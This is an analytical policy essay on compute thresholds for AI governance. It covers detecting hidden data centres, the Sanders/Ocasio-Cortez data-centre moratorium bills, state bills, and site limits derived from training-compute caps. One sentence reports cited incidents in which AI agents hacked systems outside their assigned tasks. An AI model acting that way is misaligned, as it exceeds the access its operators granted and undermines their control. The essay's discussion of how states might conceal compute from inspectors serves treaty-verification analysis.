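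The figure could also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the classifier recognised or how often it mistook another building for a data centre. False alarms would be a serious problem in a nationwide search. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million examined, several times the estimated number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

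Finding an unknown data centre is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, permits or company documents, then uses images to confirm the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable at a tenth of that size, 10 MW. The difference in detection ability is smaller than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI is a small organisation that works from public sources, and its database concentrates on the largest sites. A treaty agency with its own satellites and staff should find much more.

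### When the owner hides the site

These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if owners actively conceal their sites, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. An owner could generate its own electricity to keep the site's consumption out of utility records, and could disconnect the site from the internet. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building anyway, so outsiders would have nothing to intercept. Seismic sensors might detect vibration from underground cooling equipment, but only if somebody already suspected the location and could place them nearby, and an owner can dampen the vibration.

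Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic because they assume that a government is hiding the site and is willing to spend billions of dollars on it. They suggest that searching may work only for data centres with more than 50,000 chips. The two papers agree fairly well when they make the same assumption.

Koopmanschap and Barten also try to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster by counting chips. In the Epoch AI data they use, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to an owner. They expect that further work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a weak upper limit, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. At the time, Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total, and its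 database still covers less than half.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could secretly train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, including its servers and network equipment. Existing undersea cables can easily carry that much power, and seawater would cool the chips. The waste heat would probably not show up at the surface, except in shallow, calm water.

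Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. Nobody can do this inside a sealed steel capsule on the seabed, so the owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment. Construction would also attract attention, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and their positions can be tracked. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich government that cared more about secrecy than cost would try it, and that an underground site or one disguised as a factory is more likely. This is a problem for inspectors, because disguised factories are the type of site with the least evidence on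 detection.

### From "hard to find" to "set the limit higher"

Koopmanschap and Barten take no position on where the threshold should be, but their analysis could support an argument against setting limits below the size inspectors can find. An unenforceable limit restrains honest governments and gives dishonest ones an advantage. Once each side suspects the other of hiding small sites, both have a reason to cheat, and the suspicion may spread to the parts of the agreement that work.

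The argument is strong for a ceiling that governments would enforce only by satellite. Without inspectors or a register, a ceiling of 1,000 H100-equivalents would achieve little more than one of 10,000. But every treaty proposal with a low threshold also includes declarations and inspections, which make the argument much weaker.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit for training, and raising the limit on facility size would not make such a site less dangerous. A site with 10,000 H100s would take years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so a treaty that prohibited only runs that large could tolerate some undiscovered sites of this size. The same site could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

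A low threshold can even help inspectors. If owners must declare every cluster above 1,000 H100s, an undeclared hall with 3,000 is a violation, whatever the chips are doing. If the threshold is 10,000, the same hall is legal, and inspectors would have to prove that it was working with other halls on a prohibited run. MIRI added its memory test in 2026 to deal with the same problem among much smaller groups of chips. Honest declarations also let inspectors cross declared data centres off their list of suspicious buildings.

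Visibility is also a poor basis for a limit over time, because the computing that fits into an inconspicuous building keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At these ratios, a 10 MW hall would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in two years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows 1.6 times a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that they and MIRI both cite, this would make a new 10 MW hall almost five times as useful for training each year, with little change in how it looks from the air. A limit based on visibility would therefore have to rise over time, even as safety required a lower one.

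The burden of inspection is a better reason for a higher limit than the resolution of satellite images. Inspecting thousands of small clusters takes money and trained people, and Scher and Thiergart count risks to privacy and military secrecy among the drawbacks. A government could reasonably decide that inspecting the last few thousand sites is not worth it, but it should weigh that burden against the danger of leaving them uninspected.

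### Following the chips

The main reply to worries about hidden buildings is that inspectors can track the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no such chips. Inspectors would record each chip in a register at the factory, follow it to a declared site of any size, and later check a random sample of the chips there against the register.

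Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking could already work for new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. With new chips under control, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

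That one search is still a big problem, because millions of chips are already in use. If governments lost track of 1% of the 20.2 million, the roughly 200,000 missing chips would be enough for 20 sites of 10,000 each. A cheating government would probably set chips aside before it signed, when nobody was counting. Compulsory declarations make such hoarding illegal, and a whistleblower could expose it, but neither guarantees that inspectors will find the chips.

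Koopmanschap and Barten list further gaps in their analysis. They assume that each government enforces the rules at home and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of any agreement between them. They leave out gaming chips and other consumer hardware, legal and commercial obstacles, and what should happen after inspectors find a violation. They call their treatment of deliberate concealment very uncertain.

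Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chips before there is a treaty. They suggest that the United States monitor resales of H100s, help universities and small companies move their chips into large data centres, and require big computing providers to report where their AI sites are. Executive Order 14110 was still in force when they wrote. They thought its reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second was probably too high for this purpose, but did not propose another number.

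## Megawatt thresholds in bills to halt data center construction

Several American bills measure data centres by their electrical power instead of their chips. The best known is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 25 March 2026. It would halt construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The bill includes a 20 MW threshold, but the ban can also cover smaller sites.

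### What counts as an AI data centre

S. 4214 defines an AI data centre as a facility that meets either of two criteria. The first is that it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The second is that it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 MW and also has either racks that can each receive 20 kW or more, or a cooling system that brings liquid directly to the hardware.

The first test has no number, and the bill doesn't define "at scale" or require an agency to define it. A 5 MW hall with 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks, which most people would call large. A hospital running a diagnostic model on two servers presumably would not count. Courts would have to settle the cases in between.

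A company planning a 15 MW training hall therefore can't assume that being below 20 MW exempts it. The effective limit for new AI sites is the size at which "at scale" begins, which could be very low.

The second test doesn't mention AI. It would also cover a large cloud data centre with dense racks, a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, or a cryptocurrency mine that immerses its machines in fluid. But an official can check power, racks and cooling from the building plans without knowing what the owner intends to run. This is useful for a ban on construction, because nobody is using an unfinished hall yet.

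Almost any modern AI site above 20 MW would meet the rack condition. On the common scale, 20 H100s need about 20 kW, so three eight-chip servers in one rack would be enough. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack needs roughly 145 kW at the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. An owner could avoid the rack condition by spreading older, air-cooled chips over many racks, but the first condition would still apply if the chips ran AI at scale.

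The definition covers all the buildings and equipment on a site, so the 20 MW presumably includes cooling. Neighbouring sites count together if the same company or its affiliates own or operate them. Two adjoining halls of 12 MW each would make one data centre of 24 MW, even if a subsidiary owned the second. The same applies to sites that are "otherwise connected". If a fibre-optic cable counts as a connection, two halls in different states could be one data centre.

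### A freeze at each site's present size

From the day the bill became law, work on building or upgrading AI data centres could not "commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on unfinished halls, and a university with a 2 MW AI hall could not enlarge it. Existing data centres could keep operating, including Colossus 2, which could continue to run at 75 to 95 times the bill's megawatt threshold.

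The bill therefore caps every existing site at its size on the day of enactment, which favours companies that have already built a lot. *A Narrow Path* would instead break up the largest sites.

The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". Adding a building clearly counts, but it is less clear whether replacing old chips with faster ones that need the same power does. The definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, though, which suggests that installing new racks would count.

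The meaning of "upgrade" would affect how much computing capacity Google's Omaha site could add under the freeze. The site now has 237 MW of IT power, and the freeze would rule out the further 158 MW that Epoch AI projects by 2028. If Google could still replace the chips and reached the projected average of 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the site would grow to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. If replacements counted as upgrades, it would stay at 199,000.

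### Ending the freeze

The moratorium would last until Congress enacted laws with three sets of guarantees and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure they do not threaten health, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them. Any new or upgraded data center would have to create union jobs, receive no subsidies, have the approval of affected communities, and neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment.

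Some of these conditions are impossible to meet if read literally. For example, no law can ensure that a data centre never raises anybody's electricity bill. This may not matter much in practice, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later law could end the moratorium without meeting the conditions. The conditions are best understood as a list of what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume.

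None of the conditions concerns the size of a site. Once the moratorium ended, a company could build a data centre several times larger than Colossus 2 if it satisfied the other rules.

The bill would also require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The reports would cover eleven subjects, including water, emissions, noise, wages and land deals, but not the number of chips, their speed or the training runs they carry out. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines.

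A separate section of the bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, and the United States would not have them either when the ban began. Chip makers would lose most of their foreign market for AI chips while the freeze stopped new sites at home. This would matter far more to a company like NVIDIA than whether the threshold was 20 MW or 50 MW.

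### The House version and the bill's prospects

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and nine other original sponsors introduced the House companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (H.R. 9442), on 24 June 2026. It has the same definition, moratorium, lifting conditions, reports and export ban as the Senate bill. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, while the House bill went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs.

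LegiScan's *US HB9442* still listed the House bill as pending in committee at the end of August. *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026) reported in March that most lawmakers of both parties rejected a moratorium. Support has grown since then, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

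Data centres were a major issue in the November 2026 elections, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Forty places across ten states voted on local restrictions and approved nearly all of them, according to preliminary results in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress on 17 November to pass the moratorium.

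The bill is still unlikely to become law soon. This Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). That is four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who wants more data centers. At least one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, has publicly opposed the idea.

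### How much computing fits into 20 MW

At Epoch AI's default ratios for cooling and other overhead, a facility with 20 MW of total power has 14 to 17 MW for its computing equipment, enough for 14,000 to 17,000 H100s. With newer chips, the same facility can do considerably more computation. Its computing power is somewhat above the 10 MW at which inspectors can usually recognise a data centre from the air.

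| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in a 20 MW facility | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1 kW | 17,000 | 14 days |
| Abilene's present chips | 0.81 kW | 21,000 | 11 days |
| Omaha's projected average in 2028 | 0.44 kW | 38,000 | 6 days |
| Chips that Google adds at Omaha by 2028 | 0.22 kW | 74,000 | 3 days |

The table assumes the lower overhead of the largest cloud companies, 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The last row also assumes that Google keeps its existing chips at Omaha and runs all the new ones on the additional 158 MW. That row is the least certain, but it comes closest to what a developer could put into an empty 20 MW building in 2028. The building would have more than four times the computing power of the same building full of H100s.

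The longer a megawatt threshold stays fixed, the more computing a site below it can hold as chips become more efficient. The biggest data centre of 2010 had a capacity of about 100 MW, according to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). That is five times the proposed 20 MW threshold, yet the data centre had far less computing than a 20 MW site would have today. If computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, a 20 MW facility will exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Executive Order 14110 required owners to report, in less than three and a half years.

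A legislature that wanted to hold computing constant would have to lower its power limit as computing per watt rises, from 20 MW to about 8 MW after two years and 3 MW after four. Inspectors have trouble finding buildings that use so little power. A limit in operations per second would not need to be lowered, but officials would have to know what chips a building contains.

Chip efficiency matters a great deal for a bill that relies on megawatts alone, but it matters less for S. 4214 than for most bills to halt data center construction, because the first test in S. 4214 covers AI sites regardless of how much power they use.

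### Maine, New York, Texas and other thresholds

Maine came close to enacting a 20 MW limit in April 2026. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred state and local authorities from issuing permits for larger data centres until November 2027, while a new council studied their effects. Maine Conservation's *Governor Mills vetoes bill to pause large-scale AI data center development* (2026) describes it as a "temporary, targeted pause". LD 307 was milder than the federal bill because it had an end date and stopped permits instead of construction, so a developer that already had every permit could presumably have continued.

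Governor Janet Mills (2026) vetoed LD 307 on 24 April. She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in Jay, where a developer planned a data centre at a former mill with the support of the town and county. She did not object to the threshold or to a pause as such. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto. On the same day, Mills signed LD 713, which excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

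By early 2026, at least 12 states had moratorium bills, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce federal AI data center moratorium bill*. New York's S.9144 would pause new data centers over 20 MW for three years, and Vermont's S.205 would impose a moratorium until July 2030. In November, American Journal News reported that New York's lawmakers were still considering what would be the first statewide ban.

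Texas has gone further in practice, with a higher threshold. Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 MW or more in August 2026 and halted environmental permits in September, according to Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*. Lacalle, who opposes such measures, writes that the Texas pause put almost 20% of planned American data centres at risk of delay, and that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a formal moratorium. But The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* quotes a report that counts her among the newly elected sceptics who want projects to benefit their communities, "not stop them entirely".

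Other proposals use megawatt thresholds to decide who must disclose information or pay. S. 5054, another Senate bill, sets a disclosure threshold at 25 MW. The technology policy group Chamber of Progress has suggested a Pay Your Own Way Act, which would make data centre campuses that consume 100 MW or more pay the full additional cost of supplying them with electricity. No one had introduced it when the group published its plan on 4 November.

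| Measure | Threshold | Consequence | H100-equivalents at the power threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or AI "at scale" | No building or upgrading | 21,000 |
| Maine LD 307 (vetoed) | 20 MW | No permits until November 2027 | 21,000 |
| New York S.9144 | Over 20 MW | No new sites for three years | 21,000 |
| S. 5054 | 25 MW | Disclosure | 26,000 |
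| Texas pause | 75 MW | No grid approvals | 77,000 |
| Pay Your Own Way Act | 100 MW | Full payment for electricity supply | 103,000 |

The last column treats every threshold as total facility power and uses Abilene's ratio. It is a rough guide, especially for the last row, because a campus that consumes 100 MW on average probably has a larger capacity. Even so, all the thresholds are within a factor of five of each other, a much narrower range than the treaty proposals cover.

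### Where 20 MW comes from

S. 4214 gives no reason for choosing 20 MW, and its findings do not mention a safe or dangerous size for a site. The figure seems to have become a convention. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, recommends that states review every data centre project able to use 20 MW or more, including those with their own power plants.

The convention may come from the electricity industry. Since 2003, federal rules have classed power plants above 20 MW as "large" and given them their own procedure for connecting to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the federal regulator to write rules for connecting electricity customers above the same size. Legislators who wanted a recognised definition of a large electricity user could have borrowed this one.

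A 20 MW threshold is a reasonable measure of pressure on a local grid. A facility that drew this much all year would use as much electricity as roughly 17,000 American homes. According to Daly, the typical AI data centre uses as much as 100,000 homes do, so the threshold would also cover much smaller sites.

A 20 MW threshold is much harder to defend as a safety limit, because a facility that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four or five months with the H100s or newer chips that companies already own. Nothing suggests that the sponsors based the threshold on such a run.

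### Electricity bills and human extinction

When they campaign for the bill, its sponsors emphasise different reasons from those it gives. Almost all of the bill's 16 findings are about AI itself. They quote technology executives who expect AI to eliminate jobs, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that it will "wipe us out", and open letters that call for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Only one finding is about electricity. It describes a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

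At the press conference on 17 November, by contrast, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid, and polluted air and water. The host, the environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch, warns in *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) that American data centres could use 580 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, or 12% of national demand. Ocasio-Cortez gave both sets of reasons when she introduced her bill, mentioning electricity bills, surveillance and fake sexual images as well as "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

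The electricity argument fits a megawatt threshold best. A grid operator has to supply 20 MW whether the chips are training a model, answering customers or mining cryptocurrency, and however efficient they are. The threshold could therefore stay the same for decades without becoming weaker.

If the problem is electricity prices, a more direct solution than a freeze would be to let data centres expand on condition that they pay for the power plants and lines they need, as the Chamber of Progress suggests. By March 2026, several large companies had pledged to do this. Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances, which is a good argument for making the pledge compulsory, but not necessarily for stopping construction. The bill's requirement for community approval is a better way to address noise, water use and local pollution, which are harder to deal with through prices.

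Megawatts are the wrong measure for bills meant to protect jobs and safety. An AI system that can replace office workers will do so whether it runs in existing data centres or new ones. A construction freeze might delay this by making computing scarce, but the number of workers replaced depends on how companies use the computing they have.

The National Memo also makes a financial case for a temporary pause, arguing that investment in AI far exceeds plausible revenue and that a slower build-out could make a crash less damaging. It admits that a pause would cost construction and manufacturing jobs. This argument supports slower building in general, but it gives no reason to set the threshold at 20 MW either.

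The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), which opposes continual economic growth, wants to go beyond a moratorium. In the article on Resilience, Kirsten Stade promotes CASSE's proposed Limits to AI Act as a response to the danger of losing control of AI and to the energy use, water use and pollution involved in running it. She presents these as parts of one problem, but they can require different rules, because a company that trained a dangerous model on solar power would satisfy most environmental requirements.

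### Would a construction ban stop dangerous AI?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose construction bans because they consider them poorly targeted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call broad bans on new data centers an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash could produce. They want rules that apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

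The moratorium does badly by both standards. It would stop a company from building a data center to run a harmless model for its customers, but would allow the training of new models to continue at Colossus 2. The leaders of ControlAI oppose a building ban for much the same reason. Fist and colleagues prefer to define in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. Beyond that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to practical uses of existing AI.

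The ban is poorly targeted, but it could still slow the development of the most advanced models considerably. If the record for computing at a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would be about 11 times bigger in two years. A full freeze would prevent that growth in the United States. The most advanced models would still improve, because better algorithms would make existing sites more productive. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, those sites would be nine times as useful for training after two years, compared with nearly 100 times if they had also grown.

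Other critics worry about China. Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag". Lacalle expects Chinese data centre capacity to grow from 32,000 MW at the end of 2025 to more than 60,000 MW by 2030. He also writes that China can finish a 100 MW site in less than a year, half the time it takes in the United States.

The bill's export ban is a partial answer. Lacalle himself describes advanced chips as China's main constraint, and the ban would make American chips harder to get, but it would not stop Chinese manufacturers from making their own. The bill's findings also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of a pause, but both men made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The moratorium would begin immediately, regardless of what other countries did.

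The sponsors present the freeze as a way to control AI development as well as data center construction, calling it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Their best reply to the complaint about targeting is that the freeze would end only with a law requiring federal approval of AI products. Companies that wanted to build again would have a strong reason to accept such a law.

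But the required review applies before a product's release, so a company could avoid it by training a dangerous model and using it only internally. Stade cites incidents in which AI agents hacked systems outside their assigned tasks. Some of these happened during companies' own tests, when a review of this kind might not yet have taken place.

Sanders has also proposed a bill, with Casar, that would cover this gap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary contains no megawatt figure. If Congress passed this bill and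 the agency could enforce it, the safety case for a construction freeze would be much weaker, because the freeze's main remaining benefit would be to limit the number of chips available to anyone who broke the rules.

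## Deriving a site limit from a dangerous training run

A regulator could derive a site limit by choosing a training run that nobody should carry out and calculating the smallest site that could complete it. Three proposals give a size for such a run, either 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but no site limit. The 20 MW threshold in the moratorium bills is not tied to any particular training run.

### The three caps

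In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) presents a treaty he drafted with Akash Wasil. Miotti was then at the AI company Conjecture and later became the first author of *A Narrow Path*. Governments would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that level and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would need safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

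GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the Moratorium Threshold. The treaty makes no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The later draft by Scher and colleagues also caps training at 10^24 FLOP but leaves existing models in use.

The treaty describes compute as a proxy for what a model can do but gives no argument for 10^24 in particular. It calls both thresholds imperfect and says dangerous systems will probably need less compute over time, as algorithms and prompting techniques improve. Governments would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium.

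Governments would also have to report the location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty gives no number for "large". Its definition of advanced hardware doesn't provide a threshold either, because it includes any chip that developers could use to build a system above 10^21 FLOP, and a single H100 could perform that many operations in a month.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would pause the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Any one of these is enough, so a developer could not avoid the pause just by training more efficiently. The compute limit is stricter than the stated aim, since training GPT-4 took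 about twice as much.

PauseAI relies on compute mostly for practical reasons. Training a large model takes so many expensive chips that authorities can track them, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* adds that runs of this size are hard to hide, at least in the near future. The group expects this to change and warns that a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars to train. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips.

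In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for using compute as a regulatory trigger. They write that aviation regulators can calculate risks from past accidents, but advanced AI has no comparable record. Testing a model for dangerous abilities will also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Compute, they argue, is measurable, frontier developers need it, and regulators can act on it before a model exists. They found other measures, such as memory speed and the connections between chips, too complicated to use as a trigger.

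Koopmanschap and Barten list this proposal as a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP, but its text mentions that figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, along with 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster. The two figures would fit poorly together in a single rule, because a cluster of that speed could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel revise the threshold, using broad tests of capability. If a new model matched the previous best with a third of the computation, for example, the panel could cut the threshold by two-thirds. This is the most concrete revision method in the three proposals. But the panel would learn of an improvement only after someone had used it, so the threshold would always be somewhat out of date.

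### From a training cap to a site

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the speed of the smallest site that can complete a given run in time:

site speed = training compute ÷ (utilisation × longest run allowed)

Suppose utilisation is 40% and no run lasts longer than 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. A cap of 10^25 FLOP then limits the site's speed to 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6), or about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is the speed of 3,250 H100s at 16-bit precision.

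| Training cap | Proposals | Site limit for 90 days | Site limit for one year | One year, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Miotti | 325 H100s | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI; example in Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,250 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; Keep the Future Human | 325,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

GPT-4's training run provides a check on the method. According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 NVIDIA A100s, an older chip about a third as fast as the H100. That is equivalent to roughly 7,900 H100s. For a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, the formula gives 6,500, which is close enough for setting a threshold.

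Utilisation has little effect on the limit. Raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the limit from 3,250 H100s to 2,600. The length of the run matters more. A developer who kept 3,250 H100s busy for a year could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the cap. To keep a year-long run within the cap, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 800.

One year is a reasonable assumption for a cautious regulator to make about how long a developer would be willing to train a model. Suppose the developer must finish by a certain date and cannot change its methods after the run begins. Starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older algorithms. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the effective computation from a run of *L* years is proportional to *L* ÷ *g*^*L*. This is greatest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*, which is 11 months if efficiency triples each year and five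 months if it grows tenfold. A developer that could update its methods during the run might benefit from a longer one.

The 90-day figures assume 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, half as many chips would be enough. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run from his cap. If governments converted operations by bit length, the cap would equal 2 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, and the figures in his row of the table would double.

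The derived figures make more sense as thresholds for declaring and inspecting a site than as ceilings. Colossus 2 is about 450 times larger than a site of 3,250 H100s. A ceiling would force a company to dismantle it even if the company used it only to run models below the cap, which would break none of the three proposed rules.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", which would limit total computation directly. A chip would stop or slow down after a set number of operations until an authority renewed its licence. If each of 3,250 H100s had an allowance of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the site would stop at about 10^25 FLOP, however long that took. They expect that chip makers could add this to existing chips within a year through a software update, but that a well-funded violator might be able to tamper with it.

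### How fast the limit would have to fall

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this decline "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better training data, and they disagree widely about its speed. The most commonly cited estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed falls to a third each year. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, before developers relied much on reinforcement learning.

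Some recent work supports a figure of this size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concluded that this agrees with the estimate from training compute.

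Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six with its main method, but 10 and 20 with two others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly the compute required fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

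Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". The datasets are small, developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and a few unusual models can change the result completely. The paper's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of individual innovations by experiment. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.23 a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP, which is at the low end of the estimates.

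The table shows what happens to the 90-day limits after three years if the regulator wants to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

| Yearly gain | Source | Limit for a 10^24 cap | For 10^25 | For 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (today's limit) | – | 325 H100s | 3,250 | 325,000 |
| 2.23× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 29 | 290 | 29,000 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 12 | 120 | 12,000 |
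| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.5 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 0.3 | 3 | 325 |
| 20× | MIRI, expected | 0.04 | 0.4 | 41 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

The assumed rate of progress matters far more than any other assumption in the calculation. If a regulator planned for threefold annual progress and the true rate was tenfold, its limit would be 37 times too high after three years. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, tenfold annual progress would bring the limit down to three chips, which no inspectorate could enforce.

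*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules will probably become infeasible if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. By the same rough arithmetic, one H100 could match a present-day run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days after a little over seven years of threefold annual progress, or after three and a half years of tenfold progress.

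The higher estimates may exaggerate how fast a cap would lose its effect, because they measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Some catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Keep the Future Human would count that compute, so a model distilled from GPT-4 would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP before its own training began. The rule is sound, but inspectors cannot tell from counting chips whether someone is distilling a model.

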